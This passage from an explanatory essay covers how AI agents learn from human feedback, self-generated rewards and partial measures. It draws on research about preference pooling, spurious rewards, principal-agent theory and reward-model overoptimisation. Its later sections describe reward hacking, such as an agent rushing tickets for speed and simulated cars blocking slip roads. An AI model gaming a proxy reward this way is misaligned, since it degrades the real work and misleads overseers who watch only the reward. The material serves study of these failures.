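$$\sum_b \frac{1}{1+e^{\,u(b)-u(a)}} = \sum_b P(a \text{ beats } b)$$

The left side rises with u(a), so an option that wins more often must have a higher score.

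Suppose the shop's sales department makes 60% of the comparisons and its legal department makes 40%. Sales prefers a short reply that doesn't mention the customer's legal rights, while legal wants a one-line notice of those rights included. If these are the only two options, the reply without the notice wins 60% of comparisons and the reward model scores it higher.

Now the agent starts drafting a third kind of reply, with the full terms and conditions. Both departments prefer the one-line notice to the full terms, but legal still prefers the full terms to no notice.

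| Reply | Average win rate, two options | Average win rate, three options | Three options, if sales misreports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| With a one-line notice | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| With the full terms | – | 20% | 50% |

Neither department has changed its preferences, but the one-line notice now ranks first because it beats the full terms every time. A reward model's ranking can therefore depend on which poor drafts happened to be in the comparisons, and in deployment the agent writes the drafts.

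In the last column, sales has noticed this and pretends to prefer the full terms to the one-line notice, so the short reply returns to first place. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count is known for rewarding this kind of misreporting, so people who learn how an agent uses their ratings have a reason to exaggerate.

Comparisons also don't show how much each choice matters. Omitting the notice may save sales a few seconds of a customer's attention and cost the shop a fine. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from mostly well-off students, who would rather not read about a grant for low-income families. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the option with the highest average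 value from comparisons alone, however many there are. They also prove that the pooled ranking does match the average values, under mild conditions, if the hidden influences are random noise of the same kind for every option. Pooling is a reasonable way to deal with random slips, but not with departments that want different things.

Their own method has the reward model predict a spread of values for each reply instead of a single number. A wide spread suggests that people judged such replies by different standards. They tested it on a data set in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The text of the answers explained 89% of the variation with the helpfulness ratings alone, 77% with the harmlessness ratings alone and 53% with the mixture. The method can therefore alert a shop to an unrecorded disagreement, but somebody has to find out what it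 is about.

### Agents that answer to several people

Recording who gave each piece of feedback solves part of the problem, because the agent can then write briefly for one supervisor and in detail for another. Gan, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*, built an agent that records separately for each user which tools satisfied them for each kind of task. Users can also share a model without conflict. One model met the wishes of all three users in the OpenClaw-RL experiments, but it could do so because those wishes concerned different tasks.

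The sales and legal departments disagree about the same reply, and the customer will receive only one version. The operator has to decide which department should prevail and put that decision in the agent's instructions, because better estimates of what each department wants won't settle the question. Until then, each new batch of ratings moves the agent towards whichever department submitted more of them.

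A single person can also send conflicting instructions. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, trained agents with simulated users whose requests were vague, cluttered with irrelevant detail or inconsistent over time, and with tools that sometimes failed. On airline tasks with such disturbances, a 32-billion-parameter model completed 46% after this training, compared with 39% after the same kind of training without them. The user's real goal stayed fixed, and an evaluator scored the agent against it. The agents therefore learned to handle unclear requests with the help of a reliable reward, which is easier than learning when the reward itself is unreliable.

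### Ratings that depend on earlier work

Even a careful supervisor may rate the same reply differently in March and in June, because by June she expects more. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed this with people who trained a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain squares. Participants first watched the dog perform badly, passably or well. In the last round, every dog took the same passable route, and participants rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50. They gave that step an average of +9.8 after bad performances, −18.3 after passable ones and −10.8 after good ones.

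MacGlashan and colleagues suggest treating such ratings as measures of improvement. In their model, a rating estimates an action's advantage, which is its value minus the average value of what the learner usually does. The values below are invented.

| Reply about a late refund | Value to the supervisor | Rating if the agent is usually vague | Rating if the agent usually checks |
|---|---|---|---|
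| Vague apology | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Gives a date without checking it | 6 | +6 | −4 |
| Checks the payment record and gives the date | 10 | +10 | 0 |

A trainer who treats each rating as a reply's fixed value can undo the agent's progress. The checked reply earns +10 the first time, but the supervisor then comes to expect it and gives it 0 the next nine times, so its average falls to 1. The reply with the unchecked date, which earned +6 once, early on, now looks better.

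MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, avoids this by using each rating as an advantage. A rating of 0 then leaves the policy unchanged, so the supervisor can stop praising a habit without erasing it. They show that COACH reaches a policy that no small change would improve, as long as the ratings are in fact advantages. Shah, Halpern and colleagues later found that COACH can behave sub-optimally even with such ratings, and proved that a modified version converges (*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, 2021).

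This means the shop's ratings from different months don't share a baseline, so an agent that learns from old and new ratings together may go back to replies the supervisor no longer considers good enough.

### Standards that change

Sometimes what the operator wants really does change. If the shop extends its warranty from 12 months to 24, refusing a claim like the dishwasher owner's becomes wrong, and past approvals of such refusals become misleading.

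Gan and colleagues compared this kind of change with noise and missing feedback. Each simulated user had hidden preferences among six tools for every kind of task, and told the agent after each choice whether it was right. In the stress tests, the researchers reversed 20% of these judgments, withheld half of them, or gave every user new preferences halfway through 500 rounds. The table shows how often three kinds of agent then chose correctly on new requests. Scores are low even with clean feedback because the users often varied their choice.

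| How the agent uses past feedback | Clean feedback | 20% inverted | Half missing | New preferences halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reads a record of past successes | 32.6% | 27.9% | 30.9% | 29.4% |
| Picks the tool with the best success rate | 42.2% | 36.7% | 42.8% | 29.6% |
| Also favours tools it is unsure about | 45.6% | 37.4% | 42.8% | 41.6% |

Wrong feedback did more harm than missing feedback because it shrinks the apparent difference between a good tool and a bad one. Inverting 20% of verdicts gives a J of 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the difference appears at 0.6 of its real size. The agent then needs about 1/0.6² = 2.8 times as many verdicts to detect it as reliably. Losing half the verdicts at random only doubles the number of rounds needed. In a real shop, neither the errors nor the missing verdicts would be random, so these figures probably understate the difficulty.

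The two agents that rely on success rates responded differently when preferences changed. One always picked the tool with the best past record, so it kept choosing tools that had worked before the change and lost almost a third of its accuracy. The other gives extra credit to tools it has tried too rarely to judge. When the tools it usually chose began to fail, it tried the alternatives again and ended at 91% of its clean accuracy. It did better because it kept experimenting, much as the shop's agent had to keep posting some pumps to find out whether they worked.

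An agent can also give older feedback less weight or drop it after a fixed time. It then notices a new standard sooner but also reacts more to chance. With 80 ratings a month, three-quarters of them favourable, the 95% margin of error on the share of satisfied customers is about 10 percentage points over a month and 19 over a week. If the shop knows the date of the change, as it does for a new warranty, it can avoid this trade-off by changing the instructions that day and removing the old warranty tickets from the training data.

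Unannounced changes are harder to recognise, because a falling approval rate could mean a worse agent or a stricter supervisor. The shop can tell which by mixing a few unmarked drafts from March in with the June ones. If the supervisor now rejects drafts she approved in March, her standard has changed, either because the shop wants something different or because she has come to expect more.

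## Learning when there is no feedback

Suppose the shop gives its agent a copy of the ticket system to practise in, with invented customers and no ratings. After a few thousand attempts, the agent has learned that a large refund needs a second form and that closing a ticket sends an automatic email. It still hasn't learned whether to refund a dishwasher that broke after 14 months. A rival shop might run the same software but allow refunds for 24 months instead of 12. Because the software responds the same way in both shops, practice would be identical, and the agent couldn't learn from it that the first shop refuses this refund and the rival allows it.

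*Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) gives a general version of this argument. If a learner observes only situations and its own actions, any method that succeeds in one environment will fail in another that looks identical. *Reward-free learning*, or learning from experience without any reward, can therefore teach an agent how its surroundings work, but not what the operator wants from them. Surroundings that people have arranged can contain evidence of what those people want, like the intact vase in Shah and colleagues' experiment, but the agent needs an assumption about how people behave to interpret it.

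### Exploring before anyone names the goal

Knowing how things work is still valuable, because the agent can then put scarce feedback to better use. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much an agent has to explore so that it can later pursue any goal that somebody names. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. For each situation and each point in time, the program pretends that being there at that time is the only thing that earns a reward. It uses an ordinary learning method to find policies that get there.
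2. It runs policies picked at random from this collection and records what happens.
3. From the records, it estimates how likely each action is to lead to each next situation.
4. When somebody names a reward, it uses the estimates to plan a policy, without any further exploration.

Suppose there are S situations and A actions, each attempt lasts H steps, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a term that matters less when ε is small, the number of attempts needed is at most

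$$\frac{H^5 S^2 A}{\epsilon^2}$$

where ε is how far the planned policy's total reward may fall below the best possible. The guarantee covers any number of rewards, even if somebody chooses each one after seeing the policy for the last. A learner that knows its reward from the start needs a number of attempts proportional to S, not S², and Jin and colleagues prove that no method can avoid the extra factor in the worst case. With 1,000 situations, keeping every goal open can therefore take about 1,000 times as much practice. A developer who can list the possible goals may pay far less. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a method for N candidate rewards in which log N takes the place of the extra S. For 1,000 candidates, log N is about 7.

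The algorithm can neglect situations that are very hard to reach. Suppose no policy reaches a given situation at a given step with probability above δ. The agent could collect a reward of at most H from there, so neglecting it reduces expected reward by at most δH. There are SH combinations of situation and step, so neglecting all the hard-to-reach ones reduces expected reward by at most δSH². Jin and colleagues set δ to ε/(2SH²), which limits this loss to ε/2.

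This reasoning depends on no single step being worth more than 1. Suppose the shop considers a leak of customer records 1,000 times as bad as anything else that can happen in one step. To fit the leak into the range from 0 to 1, the shop must divide every other value by 1,000. Handling ordinary tickets as well as before then requires an ε 1,000 times smaller, which makes the main term of the bound a million times larger.

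The theory also assumes a finite list of situations that the agent can recognise, attempts of fixed length and surroundings that don't change. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extends it to situations that the learner describes by a set of features, but customer messages don't come with those features. The agent also needs somewhere safe to explore. It can try out refund forms in a copy of the ticket system, but it can't find out there how patient real customers are. Somebody still has to supply the reward after the agent has explored, but the 80 ratings a month then only have to teach it what the shop wants, and not also how the refund form works.

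### Predicting results and explaining an expert's choice

Language agents can't explore every situation, but they can try alternatives to the actions in examples of good work. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts with records of an expert doing a task. At each point in a record, the agent proposes several other actions, carries them out and observes the results, such as a changed web page or an error message. Nobody scores these results, but the paper describes two ways the agent can learn from them.

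In *implicit world modelling*, the model learns to predict the result s′ of taking action a in situation s. Training minimises

$$-\sum \log p_\theta(s' \mid s, a)$$

over all the recorded actions. This objective treats a paid refund and a leaked password alike, as text to predict, so it contains no information about which result is better. That information comes from the next stage, in which the model learns to imitate the expert's actions.

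In *self-reflection*, the model compares the results of the expert's action and its own, then writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. In an online shopping example, the expert picks a blue shirt for $15 and the model tries a red one for $30. The model explains that the red shirt exceeds the customer's $20 budget. The model then learns to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action.

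The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, the largest of the three models that Zhang and colleagues tested on all eight tasks. The figures are percentages of tasks completed, except for SearchQA, where they measure overlap with the correct answer.

| Task | Before training | Imitating the expert | With world modelling | With self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 25.0 | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
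| Science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 3.1 | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| Travel plans (TravelPlanner) | 0.0 | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| Using tools (BFCLv3) | 6.7 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Using tools in several domains (Tau-Bench) | 6.0 | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| Answering questions by search (SearchQA) | 21.0 | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 0.0 | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| Using websites (WebArena-Lite) | 0.6 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

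Both methods improved on imitation in every task, and self-reflection helped most where the agent had to plan within constraints. But in every case, imitating the expert produced a larger gain than either method then added. Experience also reduced the number of expert examples the agent needed. On WebShop, an agent with experience and one-eighth of the examples did better than an imitator with all of them, and on the household tasks, half the examples were enough.

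The agent also had to see the results of its actions. When the model explained the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, its WebShop score fell from 47.3 to 25.0, probably because it made up some of the reasons.

Self-reflection assumes that the expert was right, because the prompt asks the model why the expert's action was better. Zhang and colleagues found that it worked best with two to four alternatives per situation. With many more, some would also have succeeded, which weakened the contrast with the expert. A mistaken expert would be a bigger problem. If a supervisor's records show her confirming refunds without checking the payment record, the model will write plausible reasons for skipping the check and learn both the reasons and the habit. The shop can use the method to get more out of a few carefully chosen tickets, but the model will learn whatever standard of work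 those tickets show.

### Reactions whose meaning is unknown

Sometimes an agent gets a reaction but doesn't know what it means. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a smart speaker whose owner has her own ways of showing pleasure or annoyance. The speaker has to learn which reactions mean success while also learning which actions succeed.

Suppose the shop's agent forwards each message to one of ten departments, only one of which is right. The customer then sends either a star or a moon, and the agent doesn't know what they mean. Customers who reached the right department send a star 80% of the time, and the others send one 20% of the time. The method searches for a policy π and a *decoder* ψ, a rule that turns each reaction into a score between 0 and 1. It looks for the pair whose average score exceeds that of a bad policy, such as forwarding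 at random, by as much as possible. Xie and colleagues show that this difference equals

$$\big(V(\pi) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}})\big)\,\Delta\psi, \qquad \Delta\psi = \mathbb{E}[\psi \mid \text{success}] - \mathbb{E}[\psi \mid \text{failure}]$$

where V is a policy's true success rate. If the decoder gives only zeros and ones, Δψ is its Youden's J. Reading a star as success gives a Δψ of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

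The formula requires *conditional independence*, which means that among successes, and among failures, the reaction doesn't depend on the message or the department. When this holds, the decoder makes the same errors for every policy, so it ranks policies correctly.

If the agent reverses both parts, reading a moon as success and always picking a wrong department, both factors are negative, so their product is still positive.

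| | Star means success, always the right department | Moon means success, always a wrong department |
|---|---|---|
| Ten departments | (1 − 0.1) × 0.6 = 0.54 | (0 − 0.1) × (−0.6) = 0.06 |
| Two departments | (1 − 0.5) × 0.6 = 0.30 | (0 − 0.5) × (−0.6) = 0.30 |

With ten departments, the agent can identify the correct reading because random forwarding usually fails. With two, random forwarding is right half the time, so the agent can't tell the readings apart and could learn to send every customer to the wrong department. Xie and colleagues therefore assume that random actions are wrong more often than right. Their online algorithm also has to start by acting at random. In the ten-department example, it forwards about 1,000 messages at random, a month of the shop's tickets, before it uses anything it has learned.

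The independence assumption often fails because people react to what the agent did as well as to whether it worked. Suppose customers sent to billing always mention money and nobody else does. A decoder that counts any mention of money as success, paired with a policy that sends everyone to billing, scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. This is higher than the correct solution's 0.54, even though it sends only a tenth of customers to the right department.

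Xie and colleagues (2022) allow the reaction to depend on the action. The program learns a separate decoder for each department and a predictor of success from the customer's message. It adjusts the decoders and the predictor so that they agree on real pairs of message and reaction and disagree on shuffled ones. This can separate the reactions into two groups, but it doesn't show which group means success, because swapping the labels in both the predictor and the decoder leaves the objective unchanged, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed supervisor fits all her edits.

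The decoder's success and failure labels may be reversed, so someone who knows what success is has to supply a little outside knowledge to check them. The 2022 method assumes that, for each action, the developer can name a policy whose success rate with that action is clearly above or clearly below one half, and knows which. If the shop knows that random forwarding to billing is usually wrong, and the decoder labels 90% of those cases as successes, the program swaps the labels.

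Even the weaker form of independence is doubtful in the shop, because some customers complain about a mistake more readily than others. The 2022 experiments used standard classification data sets and recorded brain scans, so they don't show how well the method would work on customers' messages.

### Rewards that a model gives itself

A model can also score its own work. In *majority voting*, the program samples many answers to a question and rewards those that match the most common one. Other methods reward answers in which the model is more confident, as measured by its own probabilities. No user judges the work in this setting, whereas in Tan and colleagues' experiments a user's judgement of the delivered work guided the scores that the model gave its extra attempts.

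In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with majority voting, which rewards answers that match the majority answer. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. At the start of training, only 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because even when the majority answer was wrong, most wrong answers differed from it and correctly earned nothing.

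Even when 92% of rewards are correct, training can reinforce wrong answers. Suppose that of 16 attempts at a question, two share a wrong answer, one is right, and the other 13 are all different and wrong. The two matching attempts count as the majority and earn a reward, while the other 14 earn none. This makes 13 of the 16 rewards correct, but GRPO still makes the shared wrong answer more likely, and J is below zero for this question.

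Majority voting works when the model's most common answer is usually right. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 answers for each mathematics problem. Very common answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong, while those in between could be either and were a main source of false rewards. Training on majority votes makes the model more consistent, whether it is right or wrong. For example, if a model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and its wrong attempts at each all give the same answer, training pushes the first towards 100% and the second towards 0%. The average score stays at 50%, but the model stops solving the second problem.

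Gupta and Joshi cite such losses in three models, which lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while their accuracy on a single attempt stayed level or rose. Longer training does more damage. In one comparison on large training sets, every reward that a model derived from its own outputs eventually led to collapse, by about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in 260 steps, and in another study the accuracy of the sampled answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. The reward kept rising in both cases, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought that training was going well. Training on confidence rewards has also collapsed in longer runs.

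A small amount of outside checking helped a lot. In one study, correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the program chose which problems to ask about, but not when it picked them at random. In another, a formal proof checker tested the majority answer before it could earn a reward. Training this way worked almost as well as training with the true answers, with average scores of 35.40 and 35.56 over nine tests.

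Voting is less useful to the shop, because most of its questions don't have a short answer that many attempts can share. Even when drafts agree, the agreement may only reflect a common habit. If the agent tells a customer in 12 of 16 drafts that her refund is on its way, the most likely reason is that replies about late refunds usually say so. Voting rewards all 12 drafts, even if the agent never opened the payment record.

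### Why random rewards can raise a score

Random rewards, whose J is zero, can also raise a model's score, so it is unclear what many of these gains mean. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under several rewards, some of them unrelated to whether answers were correct. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

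| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse when trained with the rewards that ignored correctness. Even the Qwen model gained little from them on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model.

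Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It was right in 61% of those answers and in 28% of the rest. Random rewards raised the share with code to over 95%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training.

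They suggest that random rewards could strengthen a habit through *clipping*, GRPO's limit on the credit an update can earn for changing a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, an update can earn credit for raising a token's probability from 50% to 60%, but only from 1% to 1.2%, so common habits have more room to grow. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate that this effect is too small to explain the gains. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of the tokens in their runs of the same model, which often improved with clipping switched off. They also found gains in a version of Llama that had learned from a stronger model. They suggest that strong models benefit because they give few wrong answers, so few wrong answers can be rewarded by chance. This explains why random rewards harm strong models less, but not why they help, since on average random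 rewards don't favor right answers over wrong ones.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that the model had already seen the test problems. It could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems from partial text, but none of those in a newer test. It also completed 20% of the AIME 2024 problems, so the large gain from majority voting on that test is suspect too. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the model adapting to the prompt format, since it had scored far better without that format before any training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

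Stored answers can't be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains on newly generated problems as well. The researchers took versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its original training and trained each one further with correct or random rewards. An early version learned almost nothing from either. A version from the end of general training started at 2.5% and gained an average of 79.5 points from correct rewards, but only 4.3 from random ones. A version saved soon afterwards, when the developers had begun adding more task-focused data, started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards.

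The two later versions differed even when they trained on identical answers with identical random rewards. On one such set, the older version gained 2.9 points and the newer one 13.7, so the quality of the answers can't explain the difference. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. The best run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but no run got above 23% without it. They conclude that the model already had abilities it wasn't using reliably, and that the instruction was enough for training to bring them out. How this happens is still unclear, and the model may only have learned to produce its answers more consistently.

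The gains were also erratic. The average gain of 26.8 points came mostly from four of the eight runs. Across twelve versions from the later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8. Identifying the successful runs requires an answer key, which is a form of feedback.

### Abilities and standards

These experiments show that a higher score after training doesn't prove that the reward taught the model anything about good work. Mao and colleagues prove that when rewards are random, replacing the answer key with any other key leaves the training process unchanged, as long as nobody uses the key to choose runs or decide when to stop. The same training would therefore produce the same agent whether a shop allows refunds for 12 months or 24.

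Arithmetic suits this kind of training because its standard of correctness is the same everywhere and the model's original training data contains many examples of it. Some of what the shop wants is also common knowledge, such as adding up a refund correctly or answering the customer's question, and training without feedback could make an agent more reliable at these tasks. But the shop's refund limit and its choice between the sales and legal departments' versions of a reply are specific to that shop. The agent can learn them only from something that depends on them, such as an instruction, an example of approved work or a reaction it knows how to interpret.

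An operator who trains an agent on feedback can test whether the feedback helped. Gupta and Joshi recommend comparing a new reward with a random one. The shop could train one copy of its agent on the supervisor's approvals and another on the same approvals shuffled among the tickets, then have a reviewer check a sample of each copy's work. If both copies improve equally, the improvement didn't come from which work the supervisor approved.

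## Why optimising a partial measure harms what it leaves out

Feedback can be accurate, and much more useful than a random reward, but still cover only part of the work. Suppose the shop rewards its agent for closing tickets quickly. The shop does want speed, and it measures speed correctly, but it also wants correct answers, which the reward leaves out. Economists studied this problem in employment contracts long before anyone trained a language model.

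### Paying for part of a job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect what the tests didn't cover, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

In one version of their model, a worker divides her attention between two tasks and cares only about the total. Her employer can measure only one of the tasks. Any bonus for that task makes an hour on it worth more to her than an hour on the other, so she abandons the other. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best bonus is zero. This result assumes that the worker will do some work for a fixed wage and divide it as her employer asks.

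An AI agent's starting policy plays a role similar to that of a wage. Before any training on speed, the agent already checks some payment records because of its instructions or earlier training. It may keep this habit if the training on speed is weak, but can lose it if the training is strong.

The conclusion changes when the two tasks help each other. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the best bonus for the measured task as

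$$b = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of slightly more work on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much doing more of one task adds to the burden of the other. The denominator lowers the bonus when the measurement is noisy (σ²) and the worker dislikes risk (r). If B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ are all 1, the numerator is 0.5 when C₁₂ is 0.5 and 1.5 when C₁₂ is −0.5. So rewarding speed is safer when the agent gets faster by finding the right record more quickly, rather than by skipping it.

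Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that an employer who can't reward the activity she wants can restrict the activities that compete with it. The shop could similarly forbid its agent from promising a refund before it opens the payment record. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies their theory to AI agents, where the structure of the measure is unusually easy to inspect.

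### Speed and accuracy

Suppose the agent has one unit of effort for each ticket. It spends s on speed and the rest, a, on accuracy. True quality is √s + √a, so each extra bit of effort on either one helps less than the last. Only speed earns a reward.

| Effort on speed, which is also the reward | Effort on accuracy | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.34 |
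| 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The agent starts out careful and slow, so the reward for speed improves its work at first. Once the share of effort it spends on speed passes 0.5, quality falls while the reward keeps rising, so the reward alone doesn't show that the best point has passed. By 0.8, the reward has quadrupled and the work is no better than at the start. An agent that started with its effort divided equally would get worse from the first step.

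Raising the reward without raising true quality is called *reward hacking*. In this example, the agent does more of what earns the reward, without using a trick or benefiting from a mistaken rating.

### Omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this result. The operator cares about several attributes of the world, but the reward covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. If the agent raises the reward as far as it can and settles in one state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above that value, the agent could give up a little of it to gain a little of a rewarded one, so the reward would not yet be as high as possible.

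In their example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four scores, and the squares of those scores can add up to at most 100. If the system scores 5 on each, the total is 20. If it maximises only revenue and engagement, it scores about 7.1 on each and zero on the other two, for a total of 14.1.

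An omitted attribute may be tolerable even at its minimum. In the speed example, accuracy can't fall below zero, so quality never falls below 1.00. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two further conditions. Moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or very bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to cause such a loss. For example, a shop's reputation may be able to fall further than the politeness of a single reply.

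They also show when a partial measure helps. An attribute's *sensitivity* is the value of a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. If the reward covers the attributes with the highest sensitivities, and the agent doesn't waste resources, small increases in the reward also increase true value. At s = 0.2, a little more effort on speed is worth twice as much as the same effort on accuracy, so speed is the right thing to measure. At s = 0.5, effort on either is worth the same. A manager who could see this would stop at 0.5, and would reward accuracy instead if the agent went past it.

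This requires the manager to review the work before the agent has moved too far. An alternative is to let the agent improve the measured attributes only if everything else stays the same. Then every gain in the reward is a real gain, but somebody has to know what "everything else" includes.

### The curves of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the quality of a language model's answers rises and then falls as the model is optimised against a reward model. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimised against a small model and measured quality with the large one.

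They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n*, in which the program samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the model. They measured the distance from the starting policy as d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that quality followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

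where R is the improvement over the starting policy. The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, α describes the early gain and β how quickly the errors overtake it. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning it peaks at d = e^{α/β − 1} and returns to the start at e times that distance, about 2.7 times as far.

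With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2. Its KL divergence is log n − (n−1)/n, so it reaches that peak at about 150 answers and would lose the whole gain at about 24 million. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy, because each update builds on the last.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality fell more slowly. More training data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. In these experiments a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, since quality at any distance was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Because a reward model was used in place of the human, the curves leave out any difference between what people choose and what they want.

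### What later work has confirmed and changed

Later studies have found the same pattern in other training setups. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on pairs of answers, with no separate reward model. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same rise and fall when an AI judge scores answers against a written list of criteria, which is closer to how an office might assess work. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with a weaker judge and checked it with a stronger one. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

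The stronger judge can be wrong too, but a constant bias would shift its whole curve up or down, not make it fall while the other curve rose. The trained model had also settled into template-like answers, which is further evidence that the work really got worse.

Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean rule for how the amount of feedback affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

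$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The logarithm comes from selecting the best of a limited number of answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and no method can learn anything about answers that nobody compared. If answer quality is normally distributed, the best of 2M answers exceeds the average by at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. It explained at least 97% of the variation in the peak gain when the comparisons had no errors, and about 95% or 96% when they did. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well. Under the rule, going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 15% and justifies a KL limit about a third higher. An operator who keeps training hard while ratings accumulate slowly will therefore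 soon change the agent more than the ratings can support. However, the researchers tested only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, and did not train a policy.

The formulas describe particular experiments well, but an operator can't look up α and β for a new task. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a review, similarly concludes that the studies provide evidence for shared ways of failing but not for a universal law.

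### A correlation that breaks down

Rewarding speed can fail in the same way as rewarding silence, by changing how well the measure tracks good work. Before speed is rewarded, tickets answered quickly are usually answered well, partly because easy questions are quick to answer and hard to get wrong. But an agent rewarded for speed will rush the difficult questions too.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a definition of reward hacking on this idea. They call a reward reasonable if it correlates with true quality under a starting policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising that reward makes true quality lower than it was under the starting policy, so a mere failure to improve doesn't count. In their traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers, and higher average speed normally goes with shorter journeys. When the researchers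 trained the cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while everybody behind them waited indefinitely.

Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation under normal driving contained no evidence about it. The remedy is to penalise behaviour that is rare under the starting policy. Let r be the correlation there, and measure both gains in standard deviations under that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

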